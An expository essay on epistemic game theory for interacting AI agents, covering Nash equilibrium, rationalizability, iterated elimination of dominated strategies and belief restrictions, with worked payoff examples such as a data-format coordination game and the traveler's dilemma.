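# How strategically interacting AI agents behave when beliefs about one another are loosely constrained

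## What does it mean to constrain beliefs loosely?

A loose constraint on agents' beliefs about one another is a condition that leaves them room to be wrong. Game theory studies decisions in which each party's result depends partly on what the others choose. Its best-known prediction is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each party does as well as it can given what the others actually do. This presupposes that the parties anticipate one another correctly. Software agents from different developers may not do so when they first meet to haggle over a price or pass each other on a road. Epistemic game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces to the 1980s, starts from the agents' beliefs instead. It studies what agents may do if each chooses what it thinks is best and their beliefs about one another meet some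 stated condition.

### Games, conjectures and best replies

In its simplest form a game consists of some players, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values an outcome, so any concern for others is already in it. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. The most famous example is the prisoner's dilemma, here between two players, Ann and Bob, with Ann's payoff first:

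| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Ann does not know what Bob will do, but she has a conjecture, meaning a probability distribution over his strategies. If she assigns probability p to his cooperating, her expected payoff is 3p from cooperating and 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + p, whatever the value of p. A best reply to a conjecture is a strategy that maximises expected payoff given that conjecture. In this literature, an agent is rational if it always chooses a best reply to its own conjecture. Defection is the best reply to every conjecture in the prisoner's dilemma, so an observer who knows that Ann is rational can predict, without knowing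 her conjecture, that she will defect.

The calculation assumes, as standard theory does, that p is the same whichever way Ann chooses. If Ann thought that Bob's choice would match hers, she would be comparing 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and she could reasonably cooperate, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Such dependence is less unusual for software than for people. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists agents that condition their play on each other's source code among the reasons economists might need new equilibrium concepts.

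Players may also use mixed strategies, which assign probabilities to several options, as when someone tosses a coin to stay unpredictable. In another interpretation, now common in epistemic game theory, each player picks one definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. If mixed strategies are allowed, every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium, a profile in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually use. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players defect.

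### Two good replies, one bad outcome

The prisoner's dilemma hides the difficulty, because beliefs make no difference in it. They matter a great deal in a coordination game. Suppose Ann and Bob must each pick one of two communication channels, High being the faster, and get nothing unless they pick the same one:

| | Bob: High | Bob: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

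If Ann believes Bob will choose High with probability q, she expects 2q from High and 1 − q from Low, so High is her best reply when q is above 1/3 and Low is when q is below 1/3. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each picks High with probability 1/3 and expects 2/3, less than the 1 each would get if both chose Low.

Now suppose Ann is certain that Bob will choose Low, and Bob is certain that Ann will choose High. Ann picks Low, Bob picks High, and both get zero. Neither has made a reasoning error. Ann can even justify her conjecture while assuming that Bob is rational. She can think he will choose Low because he expects her to choose Low, and that he expects this because he thinks she expects Low from him. They get zero because their conjectures are false, and a best reply doesn't require true conjectures.

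*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives sufficient conditions on what players know for their choices or beliefs to form a Nash equilibrium. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, their choices form an equilibrium almost by definition. Two players don't need to know each other's choices for their conjectures, or probabilistic beliefs about what the other will do, to form an equilibrium. It is enough that they know each other's conjectures and payoffs and that both are rational. If Bob thinks Ann might take some action, and he knows her conjecture, her payoffs and that she is rational, that action must be a best reply to her conjecture. The same holds for Ann's beliefs about Bob. Three or more players need stronger conditions because two of them may disagree about the third. The theorem for that case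 also assumes that the conjectures are common knowledge (each player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on) and that the players share a common prior, so that any differences in their probabilities come from differences in information.

These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, since players can also reach an equilibrium by luck. But Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that equilibrium is no longer guaranteed if any one condition is dropped. All the conditions concern how much the players know about one another's choices or thoughts, and critics of Nash equilibrium have long asked how players who choose simultaneously could have such knowledge. The usual defence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it comes from a shared history or culture. For example, drivers in one country expect each other to keep to the same side because they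 grew up with the rule.

### Agents from separate developers

Whether AI agents share a background of that sort depends on who built them and how. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats deployment itself as a game. The players are the principals, on whose behalf the agents act. A strategy is a choice of which agent to deploy, described as a learning algorithm, and the payoff is the long-run reward from the resulting interaction. The principals would like to guarantee both that the agents together do well by some agreed measure of welfare and that no principal could gain by swapping in a different agent. Clifton sees two obstacles to guaranteeing both.

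One is equilibrium selection, since many different sets of agents can satisfy both conditions. Two teams might each train a population of agents in-house until the agents treat one another fairly and none gains by deviating. Each population is then in equilibrium with itself, but if the two have settled on different equilibria, an encounter between them can go arbitrarily badly, and testing either population alone would not reveal the problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee when the players' interests overlap.

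The same report includes a small experiment. The researchers fine-tuned one GPT-3.5 model on the American convention of yielding to the right for emergency vehicles and another on an Indian convention of yielding to the left. A GPT-4 Vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the researchers created the clash deliberately, so the result illustrates how incompatible conventions can cause failures but does not show how often such conventions arise. Hammond and colleagues expect failures between agents with the same goal to become rarer as systems get better at communicating, but to persist where decisions take a split second or communication requires too many resources. They also suggest that agents derived from the same base model may find each other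 easier to predict.

Agents with a common design can also form conflicting beliefs about one another. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) presents a planning method that agents can run jointly or separately. In one chase where the agents ran it separately, the pursuer computed an equilibrium in which the evader turned right at the boundary, while the evader computed one in which it turned left. The method finds local equilibria, which lack the guarantee that full equilibria of zero-sum games have.

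Developers, like their agents, can get stuck in a worse equilibrium when a better one exists. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026) studies systems assembled from the agents of several self-interested developers, and finds that these systems can have multiple equilibria, some with higher welfare than others. With generalist agents, switching to a more elaborate coordination mechanism more than doubled the cost without improving accuracy. Switching to specialists while keeping the simpler mechanism lowered accuracy from 68% to 62%. Reaching a better arrangement may therefore require both changes at once.

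People often solve such problems by picking whichever option stands out, called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) formalises this with a salience function, which scores how strongly each equilibrium stands out to a given player. A unique focal point is guaranteed only under strong assumptions, including that the players have the same salience function and break ties by the same convention. Players therefore still need matching beliefs, but now about what stands out and how to break ties.

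Clifton's other obstacle is prior selection. Agents usually have private information, and the standard equilibrium concept for that case requires a common prior over it. Independently built agents may not share one. In Clifton's example, Threatener demands resources from Target, and Target is unsure whether Threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat. If Target would lose 2 by giving in and 10 if the threat were carried out, it should give in when it puts the chance of a genuine commitment above 1/5. If Threatener thinks Target puts that chance at 1/2, it will commit and expect Target to give in. But if Target actually puts it at 1/10, Target will refuse and Threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had shared a prior and known it, Threatener would have foreseen the refusal and not made the threat.

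Clifton considers several remedies. The principals could build a single agent together, or choose their agents as a matched set. Failing that, they could agree on procedures for high-stakes encounters only, such as a common standard for judging how well a belief fits the data both sides have seen. Averaging the beliefs that the agents report would not work, because Target would gain by understating how seriously it takes the threat. Beliefs might also converge with experience, which theories of learning in games examine. But Clifton describes one obstacle to accurate beliefs in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, which is that several different models of another agent may fit the same observations.

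### Sequence and repetition

So far each player has moved once, without seeing the other's move. Theorists represent games with other sequences of moves as a tree, called the extensive form, which shows who moves when and what each player knows at the time. Suppose Bob sees Ann's move in the prisoner's dilemma before making his own. He now has four strategies instead of two, because a strategy must specify his reply to cooperation and his reply to defection, even if he never expects to need one of them. He also needs beliefs for both cases. If Bob was certain that Ann would defect and she cooperates, the ordinary rule for updating probabilities requires dividing by the probability he gave to cooperation, which was zero, so the result is undefined. Theorists therefore give each player conditional beliefs, which include a conjecture for every point in the tree where that player may have to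 move. Predictions depend heavily on what players may believe after a surprise.

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation round after round, here usually seeing everything that has happened so far. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, gives the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this one's; the payoff two rounds ahead counts δ², and so on. Endless mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ), which is 30 for a patient agent with δ = 0.9 and 6 for one with δ = 0.5. The number of strategies grows very quickly with the number of rounds, because a strategy prescribes a move for every possible history. In just three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 histories after which a player may have to choose, so each player has 2²¹ strategies, a little over two million. A conjecture about the other player is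 a distribution over all of these, and any one run of play tests only a small part of it.

### From weak assumptions to strong ones

In this theory, an agent believes a claim only when it assigns the claim probability 1. A group has common belief in a claim when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Suppose a standards body privately tells each of two developers that both their agents will use the High channel. Each developer has the information, but neither can tell whether the other has it. A public notice that both see each other reading would create common belief. Common knowledge is stricter, since what an agent knows must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes common belief as one of several less demanding variants. Since the 1960s, theorists have combined an agent's payoffs and its full hierarchy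 of beliefs about beliefs into a single description called its type.

The weakest assumption is that each agent is rational, meaning that it chooses a best reply to some conjecture about what the others will do, however strange. This is enough to determine what agents do in the prisoner's dilemma, but it rules out nothing in the channel game. Common belief in rationality is a stronger assumption that also excludes conjectures in which another agent acts irrationally. The strategies that remain are called rationalizable. In the channel game this still rules out nothing, because Ann can justify playing Low without assuming that anyone makes a mistake.

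A modeller can then add belief restrictions, which limit the conjectures agents may hold. It is common belief among the agents that these limits apply. The restrictions represent what is obvious to everyone in the setting, such as a published standard or a record of past conduct. Suppose each agent believes the other will choose High with probability at least 1/2. This is above the threshold of 1/3, so both choose High.

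The assumption at the strong end is that beliefs are correct, which yields Nash equilibrium. The ordering is rough, because a stronger assumption does not always include the weaker one before it. Correct beliefs guarantee that Ann and Bob choose the same channel but do not determine which one, so the modest restriction just described predicts more. Correct beliefs about choices also do not imply common belief in rationality. In an example by Aumann and Brandenburger, based on a game with the same payoffs, both players are rational, each is certain of the other's choice, and they play the worse equilibrium, yet one of them assigns probability 1/2 to the other being irrational.

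## What can be predicted from shared belief in rationality alone?

Rationalizable strategies are the ones that remain possible if the players are rational, believe that they all are, believe that they all believe this, and so on. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, introduced the concept independently in the same issue of *Econometrica*. Both argued that Nash equilibrium excludes choices that a rational player could well make.

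In Bernheim's definition, a strategy is rationalizable for Ann if it is a best reply to some conjecture about what Bob will do, and if each strategy she thinks possible for Bob is a best reply to some conjecture he might hold about her. Ann must be able to justify the strategies in his conjecture in the same way, and so on without end. Bernheim argues that rationality requires nothing more. In his view, whether players expect an equilibrium is a matter of psychology. He gives the example of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and tourists to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, no place is obvious.

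### Eliminating strategies in rounds

An observer can find the rationalizable strategies without constructing infinite chains:

1. Start with every strategy of every player.
2. For all players at once, remove each strategy that is not a best reply to any conjecture about the others.
3. Repeat the second step, but allow only conjectures that give all their probability to strategies that remain.
4. Stop when a round removes nothing.

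If the players and strategies are finite in number, the process ends after finitely many rounds and leaves each player at least one strategy. In the following game it leaves exactly one each:

| | Bob: Left | Bob: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: Top** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Middle** | 0, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Ann: Bottom** | 1, 0 | 1, 5 |

Let p be the probability Ann assigns to Left. She expects 4p from Top, 4(1 − p) from Middle and 1 from Bottom. The larger of the first two expected payoffs is always at least 2, so Bottom is never a best reply and we eliminate it in the first round. Top and Middle stay, because Top is best when p is above 1/2 and Middle is best when p is below 1/2. Both of Bob's strategies also stay, since Right is his best reply if he assigns Bottom a probability above 1/6.

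In the second round, Bob can no longer expect Ann to play Bottom. Left gives him 1 and Right gives him 0 against either of her remaining strategies, so we eliminate Right. In the third round, Ann must expect Bob to play Left, so Top gives her 4 and Middle gives her 0. We eliminate Middle and predict that Ann plays Top and Bob plays Left.

This outcome is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. More generally, *Aspects of Rationalizable Behaviour* (Hammond, 1991) proves by induction on the rounds of elimination that every strategy used with positive probability in some Nash equilibrium is rationalizable. The strategies in an equilibrium are best replies to one another, so none of them can be the first eliminated.

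### Dominance and the cost of computing the set

No single strategy of Ann's is always better than Bottom, since Top does worse against Right and Middle does worse against Left. But if Ann tosses a fair coin between Top and Middle, her expected payoff is 2 whatever Bob does, compared with only 1 from Bottom. A strategy is strictly dominated if another strategy, or a mixture of strategies, has a higher expected payoff whatever the others do. In a finite two-player game, a strategy is strictly dominated exactly when it is never a best reply.

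One direction of this equivalence is easy to prove. If a mixture beats Bottom against each of Bob's strategies, it also beats Bottom on average under any conjecture, so at least one strategy in the mixture must be better than Bottom under that conjecture.

The other half uses an argument of Pearce's, which *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (Zoble, 2025) adapts to a wider class of games. In the argument, Ann plays against an adversary who controls Bob's choice. Her score is her payoff minus the payoff Bottom would have given her, and the adversary wants to keep it low. Since Bottom is never a best reply, Ann can get a positive score against any mixture the adversary might use. The contest is zero-sum and has an equilibrium. Her equilibrium mixture guarantees her a positive score whatever the adversary does, so it dominates Bottom. In the example, Top scores 3 against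 Left and −1 against Right, and Middle scores −1 and 3. Ann can guarantee herself a score of 1 by tossing a fair coin between Top and Middle, and the adversary can hold her to 1 by tossing a fair coin between Left and Right.

The equivalence makes the rationalizable set quick to compute. Each strategy can be tested by searching for a mixture that dominates it, which avoids checking infinitely many conjectures. This search is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The program maximises the mixture's smallest advantage over the strategy, and the strategy is eliminated if that maximum is positive. With m strategies for one player and n for the other, there are at most m + n − 1 rounds and at most m + n tests in each, so two players with 100 strategies each need fewer than 40,000 linear programs. By contrast, no known algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium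 is guaranteed to be fast in every two-player game.

This amount of computation is small relative to the size of the payoff table, but the table can be enormous. Even in the three-round prisoner's dilemma, each player has over two million strategies, so the table has more than four trillion cells.

### Games in which little or nothing goes

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins 1 from Bob if the coins match, and Bob wins 1 from Ann if they differ. Ann can justify heads by expecting heads from Bob. He might show heads because he expects tails from her, and she might show tails because she expects tails from him. He might show tails because he expects heads from her, which is where the chain started. These beliefs justify every strategy, so nothing can be predicted from common belief in rationality alone. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player shows heads with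 probability 1/2 and expects to win half the time, whereas a player with a rationalizable strategy may be certain of winning.

Hammond discusses a version of this game that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took from a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is on a train to Dover that stops once, at Canterbury, and Professor Moriarty follows in a special train. Moriarty catches Holmes if they get off at the same place. In equilibrium, Holmes gets off at Canterbury with probability 0.6 and Moriarty goes on to Dover with probability 0.6, which gives Holmes a 0.52 chance of avoiding him. In the story, Holmes correctly expects Moriarty to rush to Dover, so he gets off at Canterbury. Hammond argues that a rational player could hold beliefs other than the equilibrium probabilities, and that Holmes may have done better by relying on his own.

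Players may even prefer to stay away from equilibrium. Bernheim constructs a game with four strategies for each player and a single Nash equilibrium, in which both use their second strategy and each get 3. The first and third strategies form a cycle of best replies like the one in matching pennies, so they are rationalizable too, and only the fourth is ruled out. If both players keep to their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they each average 3.5.

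Bernheim regards the number of surviving strategies as a serious practical problem. He shows that in a broad class of games where players choose from a continuous range, a continuum of strategies survives unless the Nash equilibrium is unique and repeated best replies lead to it from every starting point. He also gives a condition under which only one strategy per player survives. For two players, it is enough that a change in one player's choice always moves the other's best reply by at most a fixed fraction (less than one) of that change.

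Suppose two pricing agents can each charge anything from 0 to 10, and each does best to charge 1 plus half the price it expects from the other. After one round of elimination, only prices from 1 to 6 remain, after two only those from 1.5 to 4, and after three only those from 1.75 to 3. The range halves each time and closes in on 2. If each agent's best price instead rose by more than 1 for every increase of 1 in the price it expected, the range would not shrink in this way.

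### What each round assumes

In the game with Top, Middle and Bottom, the first round of elimination assumes only that Ann is rational. The second also assumes that Bob is rational and believes that she is. The third also assumes that Ann believes both that Bob is rational and that he believes she is. In general, k rounds assume rationality and k − 1 layers of belief in it. Common belief in rationality includes every layer, but a game in which elimination stops after three rounds needs only two.

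A prediction often holds even if these beliefs fall short of probability 1. Bob prefers Left as long as he gives Bottom a probability below 1/6, so he can have some doubt about Ann's rationality. But if Right paid him 500 against Bottom instead of 5, he would switch at any probability above 1/501. The predictions also depend on players knowing one another's payoffs, which is a demanding assumption for agents from separate developers. If Bob doesn't know what Ann gets from Bottom, he can't rule it out just because she is rational.

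Bernheim doubts that players check their beliefs through many layers in practice. However, he shows that some players who don't reason about one another at all still come to use only rationalizable strategies. Suppose each player makes the best reply to the other's last move. If Ann and Bob start at Bottom and Right, they move to Middle and Right, then to Middle and Left, and then to Top and Left, where they stay. In any finite game, players who adjust this way eventually use only rationalizable strategies, though they may never settle on one, as in matching pennies, where they cycle forever.

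In a finite game, the strategies consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality are exactly the rationalizable ones. This theorem, which Zoble and others in the field call the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory, formally links elimination to belief. It uses types, which here describe only what a player believes about the other's strategy and type, because the payoffs are known. A strategy is first-order rational for a type if it is a best reply to that type's conjecture. It is second-order rational if the type is also certain that the other player is first-order rational. Each higher order adds certainty that the other player is rational at the order below. A strategy is consistent with rationality and common belief in rationality if there is a type for which it is rational at every order.

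A strategy consistent with shared belief in rationality must survive every round of elimination, because a type that is certain the other player is rational cannot expect a strategy eliminated in the first round, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. Proving the converse requires a suitable type for each surviving strategy. In matching pennies, four types are enough. Ann's heads type is certain that she faces Bob's heads type, who is certain that he faces Ann's tails type. Ann's tails type is certain that she faces Bob's tails type, who is certain that he faces Ann's heads type. Each type is rational, is certain that the other player is rational, is certain that the other player is certain of this, and so on.

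Because of this converse, narrowing the prediction further requires an assumption about the players' beliefs beyond shared belief in rationality, such as a belief restriction or the Nash equilibrium assumption that their beliefs are correct.

### Three or more players

With a third player, a conjecture covers two opponents at once, which raises the question of whether it may treat their choices as related. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, show that the answer can change the prediction. In their example, which is easiest to describe as a bet, Ann plays Up or Down, Bob plays Left or Right, and Carol chooses A, B or C:

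- A pays Carol 1 if Ann plays Up, and C pays her 1 if Ann plays Down.
- B pays Carol 0.7 if the others play Up and Left, or Down and Right.
- If Carol chooses B, Ann and Bob get 2 each when they play one of those two pairs, and nothing otherwise.
- If Carol chooses A or C, Ann gets 1 for Up and 0 for Down, and Bob gets 1 for Left and 0 for Right.

Suppose Carol thinks that Ann and Bob will play either Up and Left or Down and Right, each with probability 1/2. She then expects 0.5 from A, 0.5 from C and 0.7 from B, so B is her best reply. If she must treat their choices as independent, B is never her best reply. To see why, let x be the probability of Up. The chance that Ann and Bob play one of those two pairs is at most the larger of x and 1 − x. Carol's expected payoff from B is 0.7 times that chance, while the better of A and C gives her the larger of x and 1 − x. B is therefore eliminated,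 and without it Up is always better for Ann and Left is always better for Bob. Carol then chooses A, and everyone gets 1. If correlated conjectures are allowed, every strategy in the game survives.

Bernheim and Pearce defined rationalizability with independent conjectures. Bernheim argues that players who choose separately cannot affect one another, and that a modeller should include any communication between them in the game. Hammond replies that a player's beliefs about two opponents can be correlated even if neither opponent can influence the other. The opponents might be identical twins who always make the same choice, or they might have made a plan before the game began. Brandenburger and Dekel think independence suits a laboratory where players sit in separate rooms, whereas correlation suits settings with many signals that the model leaves out.

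For software, Hammond's argument seems stronger. Copies of one program resemble each other more closely than twins do, and Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for software. Correlated conjectures are also simpler to work with. For any number of players, the strategies they can justify are exactly those that survive repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies, and the linear program still applies. With independent conjectures, the set of justifiable strategies can be smaller, and the test is no longer linear because it multiplies the probabilities of different opponents' choices.

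Brandenburger and Dekel also prove that the correlated rationalizable actions are exactly those that occur in a posteriori equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and every player finds it best to follow every recommendation, including any that the player had thought impossible. Players may assign different probabilities to the mediator's choices. Requiring these probabilities to be the same, an assumption called a common prior, gives the more restrictive concept of correlated equilibrium. Clifton warned that independently built agents may lack a common prior.

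### Infinitely many strategies

Bernheim describes a game, suggested by Mark Machina, in which two players each name a positive integer. The player with the lower number wins 1 from the other, and a tie pays nothing. A player who names 1 can never lose, and Bernheim considers it the only sensible choice. Yet every number is rationalizable. Ann can name 10 because she expects Bob to name 11, which he might do because he expects her to name 12, and so on without end. If the rules set an upper limit of 1,000, this chain has to end. No belief about the other player justifies naming 1,000, so that number is eliminated first, then 999, and after 999 rounds only 1 remains. Without a limit, elimination cannot start because there is no highest number.

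The procedure also needs more care when there are infinitely many strategies. In *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games*, Crescenzi (2026) considers a single player who picks a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that amount. Every choice is dominated, because a larger one always exists. But suppose the player first removes everything above 1/2 and then everything below it. If only surviving strategies can dominate others, 1/2 survives, though removing strategies in a different order could have left any other number instead. If strategies already removed still count, 3/4 dominates 1/2 and nothing survives.

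In finite games the two versions always agree, and the order of removal doesn't matter. Crescenzi gives the exact condition for them to agree in infinite games, considering dominance by single strategies but not by mixtures. Roughly, any dominated strategy left at the end must be dominated by some undominated strategy. This holds, for example, if players choose from a closed and bounded range and payoffs are continuous.

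The theorem about common belief also holds under those conditions. Zoble extends it to certain discontinuous payoffs, and shows that whether it holds in full generality depends on the axioms of set theory. Under the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms neither prove nor refute, there is a game with a rationalizable strategy that no type can justify. Each strategy in that game has a suitable conjecture, but the conjectures cannot be combined into well-defined probabilities over types. Software agents choose from finitely many options, so these exceptions matter more for idealised models of agents than for the agents themselves.

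### One conjecture for all plausible actions

In *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) reach a sharper prediction without assuming that players know each other to be rational. They study rules that select a set of plausible actions for each player, both in the full game and in every smaller game obtained by deleting actions. They impose two conditions on these rules, rationality and inheritance. Rationality requires all of a player's plausible actions to be best replies to the same conjecture, whereas rationalizability allows a different conjecture for each action. Inheritance requires plausible actions to stay plausible when the players discard implausible ones.

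In almost all two-player zero-sum games, only one rule meets both conditions, and it selects exactly the actions played with positive probability in the game's unique Nash equilibrium. If each action may have its own conjecture, rationalizability is the most permissive rule that satisfies inheritance.

The difference appears if Ann has a third option in matching pennies, a gamble that wins her 2 if Bob shows heads and loses her 3 if he shows tails. The gamble is rationalizable, because it is her best reply if she is certain of heads, and Bob can still justify heads. But it can't be plausible under Brandl and Brandt's conditions. The gamble is a best reply only if Ann gives heads a probability of at least 2/3, and tails is never a best reply to such a conjecture, so the gamble and tails cannot both be plausible for her. If the gamble were plausible, the players could therefore discard Ann's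 tails. Bob would then do better with tails against both of her remaining actions, so by inheritance tails must have been his only plausible action from the start. But Ann's only best reply to Bob's tails is tails, so the gamble cannot be plausible.

Brandl and Brandt's result determines which actions the players may use but not the probabilities, so Ann may still be certain of winning at ordinary matching pennies. It also covers only two players. Outside zero-sum games, several rules may meet both conditions, or none may. In Brandl and Brandt's example, a coordination game with the same payoffs as the channel game, three rules qualify, one for each equilibrium. The players must also share the understanding that judgements of plausibility persist when they discard actions. This requirement differs from mutual knowledge of rationality, and agents from separate developers might not meet it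 either.

### A unique prediction that nobody wants

When each player in a game has only one rationalizable strategy, common belief in rationality determines what rational players will do, but they won't necessarily do well. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that together provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the quality of the service, q, is the lower of the two choices. Humans and the agents all want q to be high, but each agent also has a small incentive to choose a lower quality than the other. An agent gets q + 4 if its choice is the lower, q + 2 if the choices are equal, and q if its choice is the higher. Economists call this game the traveler's dilemma.

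If both choose 7, each gets 9. But an agent that expects 7 does better with 6, which pays 10. Against a choice of 5 or less, 6 and 7 pay the same, so 6 alone does not strictly dominate 7. A mixture does, for example one that chooses 6 with probability 0.8 and 4 and 0 with probability 0.1 each. The table gives the agent's expected payoff against each choice by the other:

| Other agent's choice | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
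|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose 7** | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Choose 6** | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Mixture** | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The first round therefore eliminates 7. An agent can then no longer justify 6, the highest remaining choice. If it thinks the other agent might choose 6, then 5 is better. If it is sure the other will choose less than 6, it does better to match the highest choice it thinks possible. The same argument eliminates 5, then 4, and so on, one per round, until only 0 is left after seven rounds.

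Both agents then get 2, and the service has the lowest possible quality. The two payoffs always add up to 2q + 4, so this is also the lowest total the agents can get. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that closer alignment with the human objective would not solve the problem. Adding quality levels can make the incentive to undercut arbitrarily small relative to the range of possible qualities, yet 0 remains the only rationalizable choice. But the prediction requires one more layer of reasoning for each added level, and agents that stop after two rounds could still choose anything up to 5.

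## How much do partial facts about the other agents add?

Developers often know something about the agents theirs will meet. For example, they may know that most agents follow a published standard, or be able to read another agent's code. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (*Rationalization and Incomplete Information*, 2003) add such facts to rationalizability as a restriction on beliefs, written Δ, and call the result Δ-rationalizability.

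### Elimination under a belief restriction

When agents move simultaneously, only one step of the elimination procedure changes. A strategy survives a round if it is a best reply to some conjecture that satisfies Δ and assigns probability only to remaining strategies. Δ stays the same in every round and need not involve exact numbers. For example, bidders in an auction might commonly believe that any bid above the lowest possible valuation has some chance of winning.

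Suppose Ann and Bob must exchange data in format A or format B. They get nothing unless they choose the same format. Bob does better with A and Ann does better with B:

| | Bob: A | Bob: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: A** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Ann's best reply is A if she thinks Bob will choose A with probability above 2/3, and Bob's is A if he thinks Ann will choose A with probability above 1/3. Common belief in rationality alone doesn't rule out any choice for either of them.

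We now add the restriction that each agent thinks the other will choose A with probability at least 0.6. In the first round, Bob expects at least 1.2 from A and at most 0.4 from B, so we eliminate B for him. Ann can still justify B, because if she gives Bob's choosing A a probability of exactly 0.6, she expects 0.8 from B and 0.6 from A. In the second round, she must be certain that Bob will choose A, so we eliminate B for her too, and both choose A.

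The second round depends on Ann's belief that Bob's conjecture also satisfies the restriction. Without that belief, she might think there is a 0.4 chance that Bob expects her to choose B and will choose B himself. This conjecture would satisfy the restriction, yet she would choose B while Bob chose A, and both would get nothing. Δ-rationalizability therefore assumes common belief in the restriction. *Transparent Restrictions on Beliefs and Forward-Induction Reasoning in Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli and Prestipino, 2013) calls a restriction transparent if it holds and the players commonly believe that it does. In a simultaneous game, the Δ-rationalizable strategies are exactly those consistent with rationality, the restriction and common belief in both. *Interactive Epistemology in Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2007) proves a more general version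 for beliefs at the start of a sequential game.

A stronger restriction doesn't always narrow the prediction. In the format game, a minimum probability of 0.3 for A, instead of 0.6, would eliminate no choices, because Bob could believe Ann will choose A with probability 0.3. His expected payoff would then be 0.7 from B and 0.6 from A. Any minimum above 1/3 leads both agents to choose A, so raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 doesn't change the prediction. It matters more which format the restriction favours. If each agent instead thought the other would choose B with probability at least 0.6, both would choose B, which is better for Ann. Developers may therefore compete to shape what everyone expects.

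### Restrictions that leave nothing

In simultaneous games, tightening a restriction can remove strategies from the prediction but cannot add any. A strategy that survives the first round under the tighter restriction also survives under the looser one, because the looser one still allows the conjecture that justifies it. The same argument applies in each later round, because the looser restriction has kept every strategy that the tighter one has. The argument doesn't carry over to sequential games, where a restriction also affects how agents explain surprising moves.

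Tightening the restrictions on beliefs can also eliminate every strategy. Suppose each agent thinks the other will choose A with probability at least 0.6 but, to allow for error, at most 0.9. The first round again eliminates B for Bob. In the second round Ann would have to be certain that Bob will choose A, which the restriction forbids. She then has no allowable conjecture, so none of her strategies survives. This seemingly sensible allowance for error contradicts common belief in rationality, because a rational Bob whose conjecture satisfies the restriction never chooses B.

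One remedy is to treat the doubt as uncertainty about what kind of agent Bob is. Battigalli and Siniscalchi let each agent have several possible payoff types, which differ in how they value outcomes, and eliminate pairs of a payoff type and a strategy. Suppose each agent assigns probability 0.1 to the other being a legacy agent, which always chooses B because it loses money whenever it uses format A. An ordinary Bob still chooses A, so Ann can expect A with probability 0.9, which the restriction allows. Her expected payoff is 0.9 from A and 0.2 from B, so she chooses A if she is an ordinary agent. More generally, Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that in finite games a restriction that concerns only the other agents' payoff types always leaves some strategy in the prediction, which isn't guaranteed when the restriction is on beliefs about behaviour.

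Analysts usually model unknown payoffs with a method from the economist John Harsanyi. They list each agent's possible types, where a type specifies the agent's payoffs and beliefs, and then look for a Bayesian equilibrium, in which every type chooses a best reply and correctly anticipates what each type of the other agent would do. The result depends on which types are listed. Most applications include only one type for each possible payoff function, which implies that anyone who knew an agent's payoffs would also know all its beliefs, a strong assumption when the agent is another company's software.

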